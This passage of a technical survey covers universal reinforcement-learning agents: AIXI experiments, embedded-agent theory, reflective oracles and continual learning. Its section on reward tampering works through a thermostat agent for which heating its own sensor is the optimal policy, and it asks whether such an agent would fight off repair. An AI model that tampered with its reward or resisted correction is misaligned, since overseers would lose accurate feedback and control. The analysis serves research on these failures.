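Veness and colleagues report that the agent came close to the optimum in all eight. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the best average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best policy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then to play paper. The random rounds average 0, and there are three of them for every certain win, so the optimum is 1/4. In the tiger problem, if a new round starts after each opened door, the best policy opens a door once one side leads by two growls. This policy averages about 1.08 per cycle, so the measured 1.12 must include some luck.

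The tree search made a large difference only in the extended tiger problem, where the agent has to listen while sitting, then stand up, then open a door. If its later actions are random, even the first steps of this plan look bad. In the other tasks, learning an accurate model seems to have mattered more than planning.

The agent did at least as well as two rivals, U-tree and Active-LZ, on every task where the researchers could compare them. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and could not handle the 19,683 possible observations in noughts and crosses. U-tree did well on most tasks but took up to two days to process 50,000 cycles. The comparison is imperfect because Veness and colleagues wrote their own versions of both rivals, and because the rivals choose actions without a search and so need less computation per action. The researchers also chose a context length and a planning horizon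 for each task. A universal agent would have to work without such task-specific choices.

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ hidden states. The agent observes only nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight, and some signs of food. Its average reward rose with both training and search time over 250,000 cycles. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Nobody knows the optimal score for this game, so it is unclear how much the agent had left to learn.

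### What short contexts give up

In Pac-Man, each cycle takes up 26 bits of the history and the context holds 96 bits, so the agent predicts from fewer than four cycles. With the same settings in the T-maze, the signal would drop out of the context within four cycles. No fixed context is long enough against the opponent who guesses the side the agent has played more often.

Veness and colleagues prove that the predictions become accurate in m-th-order Markov environments that don't change over time, if the context is long enough. The total expected squared error then grows only logarithmically with the number of cycles. They argue that if the agent can also recover from its mistakes in such an environment, its average reward approaches the optimum, though they admit that the argument isn't completely rigorous.

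A longer context needs little extra computation, since the time per bit grows only in proportion to D. The bigger problem is data, because every ending needs its own counts. Veness and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. They suggest replacing the last D bits with D yes-or-no questions about the whole history. In the T-maze, "Was the signal left?" would be enough, but the designer would have to know which questions to ask.

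### Universal agents on a grid

Aslanides and colleagues used a similar tree search to compare several universal agents on grids of 10 × 10 tiles. A dispenser on one tile gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent is there. The agent loses 1 for moving onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. The agents chose each action after 600 simulations, each six cycles long, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs.

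The experiments used two classes of candidate environments. In the first, the agent knows the maze and is uncertain only about which tile has the dispenser, so there are at most 100 candidates. In the second, it is uncertain about the contents of every tile. The Bayesian agent, which plans like AIXI but with these smaller classes, explored more and earned significantly more with the second class, because there was more to learn. With either class, it had mostly stopped exploring after about 150 cycles. On a larger grid, it settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one, which resembles Orseau's "good enough" effect.

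Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayesian agent, although it has the better theoretical guarantee. When it draws a candidate, the best policy for that candidate is to walk to one tile and wait there, so it searches the maze slowly. If the tile is more than six steps away, the reward is beyond the planner's horizon. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten cycles, because planning with one candidate is faster than planning with a mixture.

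These results don't contradict the theorems, which concern the distant future and assume perfect planning. The experiments use a discount of 0.99, so six cycles account for only about 6% of the total weight. The results therefore reflect the planner as much as the agents.

A third agent always acted on the simplest candidate that still fitted its history. It clearly beat the Bayesian agent when the dispenser always gave a reward. However, the researchers had ordered the candidates so that dispensers near the start counted as simpler, so this agent searched there first. The Bayesian agent gave all tiles equal weight and often went deeper into the maze before it had checked the nearby ones.

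The researchers also tested agents that ignore reward and only look for new information. Two of them seek percepts to which the mixture assigns low probability, which makes them vulnerable to noise. They would never stop watching a tile that shows random pictures. An agent that maximises information gain stops watching such a tile once its mixture weights stop changing. In one run, this agent ignored the dispenser and had explored more than 90% of the maze by cycle 440.

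### Training a network on random programs

A neural network could in principle learn to predict like a much larger mixture. The designer draws programs at random, runs each for a limited time, and trains the network to predict the next symbol of the output. If the penalty for each prediction is −log of the probability given to the correct symbol, no predictor has a lower average penalty than the Bayesian mixture of these programs. Training therefore pushes the network towards the mixture's predictions without explicitly weighting the programs or applying Bayes' rule.

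For example, let half of the training sequences consist only of ones and the other half of fair coin flips. After three ones, the mixture gives these two sources weights of 8/9 and 1/9, so the probability of another one is

8/9 · 1 + 1/9 · ½ = 17/18

A network that minimises the average penalty has to give the same answer.

How closely a real network approximates the universal mixture depends on its size and training, and the time limit excludes slow programs. Even with more training, the network will still mispredict a program that runs it and always outputs whichever bit the network gives the lower probability. The universal mixture would eventually predict this program well.

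A language model is also a network trained to predict the next symbol, so an agent built on one resembles AIXI in using predictions based on a long history to choose actions. But this is only an analogy, because human-written text is not a sample of random programs, and so the argument about the lowest penalty gives no reason to expect universal weights. AIXI also compares all its possible plans, which an agent that predicts well need not do. To measure the resemblance, researchers would need tasks with known candidates, where they can calculate the mixture's predictions and the best actions and compare them with what the agent does.

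## What happens when the agent is part of its environment?

A program that runs on a real computer is part of the world it acts on. Its memory can fail, its owner can replace its code, and the world may contain copies of it. But in the model used so far, the agent and environment affect each other only through actions and percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him.

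In this model, no event in the environment can change the agent's policy π. Critics say that AIXI therefore can't believe in a world that contains AIXI, ignores changes to its own hardware, and has a motive to tamper with its rewards. Only part of this criticism follows from the definitions.

### AIXI is not among its own candidates

AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its candidate environments, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is not one of them. The guarantee that the mixture's predictions become accurate therefore doesn't cover such an environment.

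It doesn't follow that AIXI would predict badly there, because a missing guarantee is not a proof of failure. Wyeth and Hutter looked for such a proof by studying *joint AIXI*, the most direct way of putting the agent inside its environment. It applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, as if a single program produced both the actions and the percepts. The agent's own action then changes the weights:

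w(ν|ha) = w(ν|h) · ν(a|h) / ξ(a|h)

Joint AIXI takes the best action according to the resulting predictions, so it would treat its decision to pull a lever as evidence about how good the lever is.

Suppose each action is 0 or 1 and the percept simply repeats it. AIXI's usual mixture learns this environment whatever the agent does, because the environment is one of its candidates and never falls below its prior weight. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the joint mixture has no such guarantee. For some sequence of actions, it never stops assigning the correct next percept a probability noticeably below 1.

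Rescaling the joint mixture's probabilities for the next symbol to add up to 1 lets the mixture learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| For some sequence of actions, the joint mixture fails to learn the copying environment | Proved |
| After rescaling, it learns every deterministic environment | Proved |
| After rescaling, it also learns random environments | Open, but Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely |
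| On some histories, AIXI's usual mixture predicts far worse than the joint mixture | Conjectured |
| Joint AIXI fails when it chooses its own actions | Open |

The last row is the failure people usually have in mind. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions. The harmful sequence is uncomputable, and Joint AIXI might never produce it.

### Damage to the agent's hardware

AIXI can represent many kinds of damage. If a falling anvil would crush the agent, some candidate environment predicts a reward of 0 from then on. If someone swaps two motor cables, another candidate treats "left" as "right". But no candidate can represent a change in how the agent chooses. Expectimax takes a maximum at every later cycle, so AIXI always plans as if it will keep choosing the best action.

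In a made-up example, an agent receives a reward of 0.8 for pressing the correct one of two buttons, which a display indicates, and 0 for pressing the other. Every hundredth cycle, it may instead overclock its processor, which gives a reward of 1 but makes it press buttons at random for the next twenty cycles. Overclocking gains 0.2 immediately but then loses an average of 0.4 per cycle, or about 3.2 in total when discounted with γ = 0.9. AIXI's value estimate includes only the gain, because its planner calculates the next twenty cycles as if every press will be correct.

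Experience may not correct the mistake. After the first lapse, the history contains wrong presses that earned no reward, as the candidate with the correct rule predicted. Since AIXI doesn't count actions as evidence, it expects to press correctly next time and overclocks again. An agent that predicts its own actions, such as Self-AIXI, could use the same history to learn that overclocking makes its presses random.

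The planning error follows from AIXI's definition, but the lapse has to be added, because every action in the formalism comes from π. The argument that a real machine built like AIXI would wreck itself is therefore informal. It also depends on what the machine has learned. If the machine had read reliable warnings, it might give enough weight to candidates that predict low rewards after overclocking, and leave its processor alone.

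### Tampering with the reward

The agent receives its reward as a number in the percept. Suppose the thermostat can also install a small heater next to its own sensor. This takes three cycles without reward, after which the reading stays at 20 degrees however cold the room gets. If honest control earns an average of 0.9 per cycle, the discounted totals are:

| | Control the room | Heat the sensor |
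|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 9 | 0.9³ · 10 = 7.3 |
| γ = 0.99 | 90 | 0.99³ · 100 = 97.0 |

Tampering is the best policy for the more far-sighted agent, as the theory defines "best", so more data or computing power would not change this. The formalism treats a warm room and a warm sensor as the same unless some percept differs between them. A utility function over histories could penalise tampering that shows up in the observations, but the agent might be able to tamper with the observations too.

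AIXI might not find such an opportunity in practice. It would have to give enough weight to candidate environments in which tampering works, and it may stop exploring before it finds one. Whether it would also fight off anyone who tried to repair the sensor depends on the environment and the agent's beliefs about it.

### Agents that model each other

The missing-candidate problem also arises between agents, since each is part of the other's environment. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian agents that repeatedly play a known game and observe each other's actions. If each agent's prior gives positive weight to the policies the others actually follow, a condition called the *grain of truth*, their play approaches that of an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

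The grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, show this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose every candidate policy cooperates until some cycle t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best reply to any mixture of these policies is again one of them, so the class contains a grain of truth. If "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the class loses this property because the best reply is no longer in it.

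Adding the missing reply to the class changes the other agent's beliefs and hence its best reply, which may then have to be added too, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The class therefore has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best replies to beliefs about its members.

### Reflective oracles

Giving the agents a halting oracle would only move the problem up a level, because the oracle can't answer questions about programs that use it. A *reflective oracle* can answer such questions. Its queries have the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability above p?", where T may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

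The last rule avoids the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite. A definite yes makes it output 0 and a definite no makes it output 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule allows a random answer in that case. When a program might never output anything, the oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1.

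An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions α and β. With values between 0 and 1, it constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ · [1 + Q*(h,α) − Q*(h,β)]

and asks whether this is above 1/2. If so, α is better.

In the game of matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 wins if the coins match, and agent 2 wins if they differ. If agent 2 shows heads with probability q, then in a single round heads is worth q to agent 1 and tails is worth 1 − q, so the formula gives q. Agent 1 is therefore asking the oracle whether agent 2 favours heads, while agent 2 asks a similar question about agent 1. The oracle can't consistently give both agents definite answers. If agent 1 were sure to show heads, agent 2 would show tails, and agent 1 should then show tails as well. The oracle has to make each agent show heads with probability 1/2, which is the equilibrium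 of the game.

Leike and colleagues prove that the class of environments computable with a reflective oracle contains a Bayesian mixture over the whole class. An optimal policy for this mixture is also computable with the oracle. An environment can therefore contain other equally powerful Bayesian agents and still belong to this class. They also show that some reflective oracles are limit computable. Their algorithm extends a partial oracle query by query, backtracking whenever its answers become inconsistent, and each answer eventually settles.

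The oracle's class does not meet the assumptions of earlier theorems that seemed to rule out a large class with a grain of truth. Dean Foster and Peyton Young, for example, added small random real numbers to the rewards, so two actions almost never have exactly equal values and rational agents never randomise. The oracle's class is countable and excludes almost all such rewards. The oracle also influences the agents' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal.

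### Learning an unknown game

Kalai and Lehrer's agents know which game they are playing. A grain of truth is not enough for Bayesian agents that don't know the game. Leike and colleagues describe two agents that play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that they have an opponent. Under dogmatic priors, agent 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever and agent 2 always shows heads, so agent 1 wins 2/3 of the rounds and agent 2 wins 1/3. Either could win every round by changing its policy, but each believes that deviating would probably lead to hell.

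Thompson sampling explores enough to avoid this. If every agent uses Thompson sampling over the oracle's class, then in any computable game and for every ε > 0, the probability that a given agent's policy is within ε of its best response approaches 1. For each agent, the game and the other agents form an environment in that class, so the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the value of its best response approaches 0. This gap is never negative, so if its expected value is 0.001, the probability that it is at least 0.05 is at most 2%.

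The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Leike notes that two Thompson samplers may never learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agents would respond well after histories that never occur.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) fills gaps in this work. The 2016 paper claimed that its class satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but didn't construct the required class of policies. Wyeth and colleagues construct it and prove that Bayesian agents converge in known repeated games without added exploration. They also show that the agents don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, although the earlier paper had said they do. For Thompson sampling, they require prior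 weights that sum to 1, because otherwise the agent might fail to draw any environment.

The same construction gives Self-AIXI a class of candidate policies that includes its own policy, as the original convergence proof assumed. The proof's other main assumption, about how well the agent performs after unusual actions, remains unproved for any such class.

All these results require every agent to use the same reflective oracle, and this assumption is the weakest part of the solution. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify for independent players, but more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself and, more speculatively, for members of a common culture.

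### An agent that predicts itself

Agents in these games still assume that their own choice gives no evidence about what the others are choosing at the same moment. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. Their *embedded Bayesian agent* considers candidate "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates the candidates' weights after both, as in joint AIXI, but here the class of candidates can contain the agent itself.

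AIXI evaluates an action with weights that reflect only past percepts. The embedded agent first updates its weights as if it had observed itself taking the action, and then predicts what will follow. This update makes no difference if the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent. Otherwise, the agent's own action can be evidence about other agents.

In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Meulemans and colleagues use, mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.4 each to "both cooperate" and "both defect", and 0.1 to each of the two mixed outcomes:

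| | Expected reward for cooperating | For defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Other's choice treated as independent | 0.5 · 2 = 1 | 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 3 = 2 |
| Own choice treated as evidence | 0.8 · 2 = 1.6 | 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 3 = 1.4 |

The embedded agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself, because it cooperates whenever the other player makes the same choice with probability above 3/4, and for an exact copy this probability is 1.

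The universal prior gives more weight to universes with such links between agents. If a program for one agent has 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents may take 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior always links the agent's policy to its environment to some extent. Averaged over universes according to the linked prior, that prior's prediction errors are no larger than those of a prior that ignores the links, though they can be larger in a particular universe.

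The choice rule is controversial. It follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the action causes. Since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, a causal reasoner gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential rule as rational for embedded agents, and add that it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. Their theorems describe how agents that follow this rule behave, but can't show that the rule is right.

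With a grain of truth, the embedded agent's predictions become accurate, including those about itself. In repeated games, such agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, where each responds optimally to its own beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts them. Two agents might cooperate forever because each believes the other would match a defection in the same round, a belief they never test. To supply the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles or a new construction, the *reflective universal inductor*, which can predict programs that use the same inductor.

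Self-prediction solves the overclocking problem only if the agent uses it for planning. The full planner of Meulemans and colleagues optimises all its future actions and ignores its predictions of them, so it would still expect twenty correct presses. Their one-step planner assumes that it will later act as it predicts, and could learn to avoid overclocking. Both planners still have as much reason to heat the sensor, because the reward is still part of the percept.

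### Keeping or rejecting the separation

Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's decision to keep actions separate from what the environment generates. With this separation, strange sequences of actions cannot prevent the mixture from learning a simple environment. Treating the two as separate is nearly accurate for a chess program, but not for a robot that can open its own case.

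Reflective versions of AIXI keep much of this theory while allowing the environment to contain other agents as capable as the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent but seriously limited. The agents have unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies for a machine that improves its own code.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 with *space-time embedded intelligence*. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. The computation can change these bits like any others, so damage to the agent needs no special treatment. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

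Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed *infra-Bayesian physicalism* in 2021, objects to the cybernetic framework because its hypotheses have to predict the percepts of one particular agent. A physical theory describes the universe from no particular point of view, so it needs an extra rule to locate the agent's sensors. If the theory takes 1,000 bits and the rule takes 300, a 1,200-bit program that generates only the agent's percepts gets 2¹⁰⁰ times as much prior weight, even if it describes a bizarre world. Kosoy's hypotheses instead describe the physical world and which computations take place in it, including the agent's own.

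## Should reinforcement learning start from histories instead of Markov states?

Hutter's school has worked with histories since 2000, but most research on reinforcement learning still starts by defining an MDP. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) argues that an MDP is the wrong starting point for agents that should keep learning as long as they run. The criticism comes from inside the field, since Bowling's own poker program, DeepStack, rested on all four foundations that the paper disputes.

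### The four foundations

| Standard practice | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|
| The environment is an MDP, usually one where the agent can return to earlier states | A history process, which assumes almost nothing about the environment |
| The goal is a lasting product, such as an optimal policy | Good behaviour in response to experience, with no separate training and testing |
| The expected sum of rewards measures success | Hindsight rationality, which compares the agent with what it could have done in the situations it reached |
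| Benchmarks consist of episodes that restart | Environments without restarts or a clear Markov state |

Each foundation makes the others seem necessary. Researchers who want an optimal policy need an environment where one exists and an agent can find it, such as a well-behaved MDP. Restarts let the agent revisit states, as the theorems for MDPs require, and give researchers independent samples of the total reward, from which they can estimate its expected value. Benchmarks with a clear optimal policy then favour algorithms that look for one.

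Replacing only one foundation therefore achieves little. Without restarts, for example, an agent's average reward may mainly reflect which part of the environment it happened to reach. Bowling and Elelimy add that switching to POMDPs would not help, because they object less to the formalism than to the assumptions that usually come with it.

### The history process

The *history process* keeps the general environments of Hutter's model, except that the reward is a function of the latest action and observation. The agent has three parts:

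- a fixed map S from histories to finitely many states
- a set Π of policies that choose actions from these states
- a learning rule σ that picks a policy from Π after each history

The agent's states are its own summary of its history and need not be Markov. Since the environment can be almost anything, no theorem can guarantee the agent a particular reward in advance. Bowling and Elelimy instead want guarantees in hindsight, for example that an agent choosing between levers did nearly as well as the single best lever would have.

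### Hindsight rationality

After any history h, the rest of the interaction is itself an environment, which starts from h. As the agent acts, it passes through a series of such "worlds", and hindsight rationality asks how well it has adapted to them. A *deviation* φ is a systematic change to the agent's policy, for example replacing it with one fixed policy. The *deviation regret* after T cycles is

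the average, over the T worlds, of (expected discounted reward with φ − expected discounted reward without φ)

Both rewards count from the start of the respective world. An agent is *hindsight rational* for a set of deviations if its regret for each of them approaches 0. (A negative regret is no cause for concern, because it means the deviation would have done worse.)

A longer version of the paper, by Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), has an example with two states. Staying pays 1 per cycle in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and switching between them costs 10. The agent starts in state 2, and γ is 1/2. Suppose it switches in the first cycle and then stays in state 1 forever. Compare it with the deviation "always stay":

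| World | Always stay | The agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle, in state 2 | 4 | −10 + ½ · 2 = −9 | 13 |
| Every later cycle, in state 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The regret is 13/T, which is 0.13 after 100 cycles and approaches 0. The agent is right to stay in state 1, because going back to state 2 is worth only −10 + ½ · 4 = −8. Its value would still appear too low by 2 in every later cycle if we compared it with a life spent entirely in state 2. With γ = 0.95, staying is worth 20 and going back 28, so the deviation "go back to state 2 and stay there" has a regret of about 8 for as long as the agent remains in state 1.

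Like asymptotic optimality, this standard does not penalize an agent for past mistakes, including falling into a trap. Elelimy and colleagues suggest letting the evaluation horizon grow slowly so that an agent in a bad situation still has a reason to leave, though this helps only if escape is possible.

The standard also can't rank agents, because different agents can end up in different situations. Suppose the first action leads either to rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, or to Go against a strong opponent. An agent that happens to choose the first game will earn more than a much better learner that chooses the second. Deviation regret evaluates each agent only within its own game, so it can't show which agent is better. Elelimy and colleagues call this a fair objection and accept that leaderboards may still need expected reward.

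An agent can estimate its regret from its own history if it acts randomly enough. Suppose it flips a coin each cycle to decide whether to stay or switch, and the deviation is to stay for three cycles. The coin produces three stays in a row one time in eight, so the estimate multiplies the reward by 8 when that happens and counts 0 otherwise. Elelimy and colleagues prove that such estimates approach the true regret. But the multiplier grows exponentially with the horizon. It would be about 10¹³⁸ for the 459 cycles that cover 99% of the discount weight when γ = 0.99, so practical versions would need other estimators.

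In their experiment, PPO, a standard algorithm, controlled a simulated swimming robot for 50 million steps without restarts. In all ten runs, PPO learned for a while and then failed, and by 20 million steps it was no longer learning in any of them. Policies saved earlier in the same runs would almost always have earned more reward, so the network could represent a better policy but didn't keep it. This is good evidence that methods designed for episodes can fail without them. It is weaker evidence against MDPs, because simulated robots usually come close to being MDPs, and the way the network was trained may have caused the failure.

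### Agents that never stop learning

Bowling and Elelimy's argument depends on there being problems where learning should never end. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning. An earlier review, *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020), instead classified such problems by what changes in the environment and what drives the change.

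"Stop learning" is hard to define. Abel and colleagues define an agent as a function from histories to action probabilities, which is a history-based policy. Q-learning with given starting estimates and step sizes is such a function, since the same history always produces the same estimates and hence the same action probabilities. The agent may respond differently to the same observation later, but the function never changes, so a fixed policy over histories can be a complete learning algorithm.

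Abel and colleagues distinguish learning from mere behaviour by choosing a set of simpler agents, the *basis*, and describing an agent as switching between them. The agent stops learning if, after some history that can occur, it acts like a single member of the basis forever. A problem is continual, relative to a basis, if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

Against the opponent who guesses the side that the agent has played more often, the agent can win every round only by starting with tails and then alternating.

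| Agents allowed | Basis | Best agent | Continual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deterministic agents | Always heads, always tails | Alternates, so it switches forever | Yes |
| All deterministic agents | The same two and the alternating agent | Alternates, so it is in the basis from the start | No |
| Only agents without memory | The same agents | Flips a coin forever | No |

The game is the same in all three rows. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, every continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. They defend this dependence on the basis by arguing that any definition of learning needs some arbitrary reference point, but that in practice the basis is not arbitrary. For instance, if the agent is a neural network of a certain size, each setting of its weights is a member of the basis.

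In their experiment, the environment switched at random among ten MDPs, about once every 1,000 cycles. The agent saw the current state but not which MDP was active. Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more than Q-learning with a step size that shrank to zero, as the classic convergence theorem requires, because it adapted faster after each switch. Ten updates with a step size of 0.1 move an estimate about 65% of the way to a new value, compared with 1% for a step size of 0.001.

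This environment is also a finite POMDP, in which the active MDP is part of the hidden state. A fixed policy could use the history to work out which MDP is active, and the best such policy would earn at least as much as either learner. The experiment shows that an agent whose policies can depend only on the current state should keep changing its policy. The choice of basis determines whether we call this continual learning or a substitute for memory.

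### A world bigger than the agent

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave a reason to expect such limits everywhere. According to their *big world hypothesis*, the world is far too complex for any agent in it to represent fully. Every state the agent keeps is therefore an approximation, and the world can seem to change unpredictably even if its rules never change.

For example, suppose an agent walks across a floor with black and white stripes, each 100 tiles wide, and has to guess the colour of every tile before seeing it. If it never changes its guess, it is wrong half the time. If it can store only one guess, it does best to replace that guess whenever it is wrong, which leads to one mistake per stripe. An agent that could also count to 100 would soon make no mistakes, so the first agent has to keep adjusting only because it has too little memory.

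The theory of universal agents assumes the opposite. AIXI has unlimited computing power, and the true environment is among its candidates. According to MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018), an agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it, think through every course of action and, if uncertain, keep every possible environment in mind. An agent inside its environment can do none of this in any straightforward way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that such an agent can't store even one correct hypothesis about the world. Bayesian learning by elimination then loses its usual justification, because the evidence would eventually count against every candidate.

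Limited agents may therefore need a different theory of learning. Leung's *Learning in a Small/Big World* finds that the best way to learn with bounded memory is almost Bayesian if the memory is much larger than the number of possible states, but very different from Bayesian learning otherwise. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) concludes that with limited computation, the regret per cycle typically doesn't vanish, and that constant adaptation can help even in an environment that never changes.

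*The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that an agent embedded in its environment is constrained whatever its capacity, so a larger computer would not remove these limits. This supports the big world hypothesis in principle, but doesn't show how much an agent loses on a particular task, where most of the world may be irrelevant.

### Learning after deployment

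*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) uses the hypothesis to argue that agents should keep learning after deployment. Developers usually train an agent, freeze it and retrain it when its performance drops. The paper concerns agents that can't reach an optimal policy with their resources but still receive a reliable reward after deployment. If no policy the agent can reach is best in every situation, and the reward measures how well the current policy is doing, then an agent that doesn't learn from the reward performs worse than it could.

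Behdin and colleagues use the history process, so a state is the agent's compressed history, meaning whatever it has kept of its past, and its policies can respond only to that. After deployment, the agent meets new situations for which its current policy is inadequate. Its own actions change the world, as when recommendations alter users' tastes. Machines wear out, designers revise their goals, and events occur that never occurred in training. The learning rule has to keep changing the policy to make up for what the compressed history and the limited set of policies can't handle.

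Their industrial evidence comes from two companies' own reports. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, learns from user feedback and updates its model every 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reported 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft reported that a system that continually learned how to match drivers and riders brought in more than $30 million in additional revenue per year. Both results show that continual learning can work at scale, but not how much of the gain came from continuing to learn rather than from using reinforcement learning or fresher data. Cursor's reward also covers only a single suggestion, so its success provides little evidence about long histories.

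A small experiment isolates the effect better. In the Rusting Pendulum, an agent must swing up a rod while friction in the joint increases. Behdin and colleagues compared an agent that kept learning with frozen copies of its policy, taken every 30,000 steps. The later copies did as well as the learner when friction was constant, but did worse when it increased. However, the agent observes only the rod's position and speed, and its policy has no memory from which to infer the friction. A frozen policy with memory, trained on many levels of friction, might have adapted too. Behdin and colleagues accept that such adaptation can in principle count as continual learning, but doubt whether a limited context is enough.

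They also accept that some systems don't need any of this. A checkers program that has solved the game can't improve, and an agent that gets no reward after deployment has nothing to learn from. They answer the concern that developers can test a frozen policy more thoroughly by arguing that such a policy may become unsafe as the world changes. That is true, but an agent that keeps changing may also stop behaving as it did when its developers tested it. Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy.

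### The case for MDPs

The best argument for the standard foundations is what researchers have achieved with them. Elelimy and colleagues themselves list programs that play Atari games, Go and poker, race simulated cars and steer balloons through the stratosphere. In each case, designers found a state that was good enough and could train the agent before using it.

MDPs also come with algorithms whose regret has a known bound after any number of cycles. Behdin and colleagues concede that the standard convergence results depend critically on the Markov property, and ask researchers to find out which still hold without it. So far, there are few comparable results for the history process. Elelimy and colleagues prove that an agent can estimate its deviation regret, but they don't provide an algorithm that drives it to zero.

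One can reject the MDP as a description of the world and still use methods designed for it, as Hutter does with the surrogate MDP and Dong and colleagues do with Q-learning. Their guarantees depend on how well the states represent future value, so a good summary of the history remains valuable under either approach.

### Evidence that could decide the question

Common test methods hide the difference between the two approaches. Researchers often choose an algorithm's settings by testing them over the agent's entire lifetime, which nobody can do with an agent that lives only once. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, found that standard and continual algorithms did equally well under such tuning, but that the continual algorithms did better when tuned on only a fraction of the lifetime.

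A fair comparison would therefore give each agent one long run without restarts and allow tuning only on a short first part. It would include frozen policies both with and without memory, since the experiments with switching MDPs and the Rusting Pendulum did not test one with memory, and it would vary the memory's size. If the frozen policy caught up as its memory grew, a richer state would be the better solution, and methods built on MDPs could stay largely as they are. If the agent that kept learning stayed ahead at every practical memory size, on tasks not designed to change, the result would favour Bowling and Elelimy. An algorithm that provably achieves low deviation regret and also earns more reward than the standard methods would further strengthen their case.
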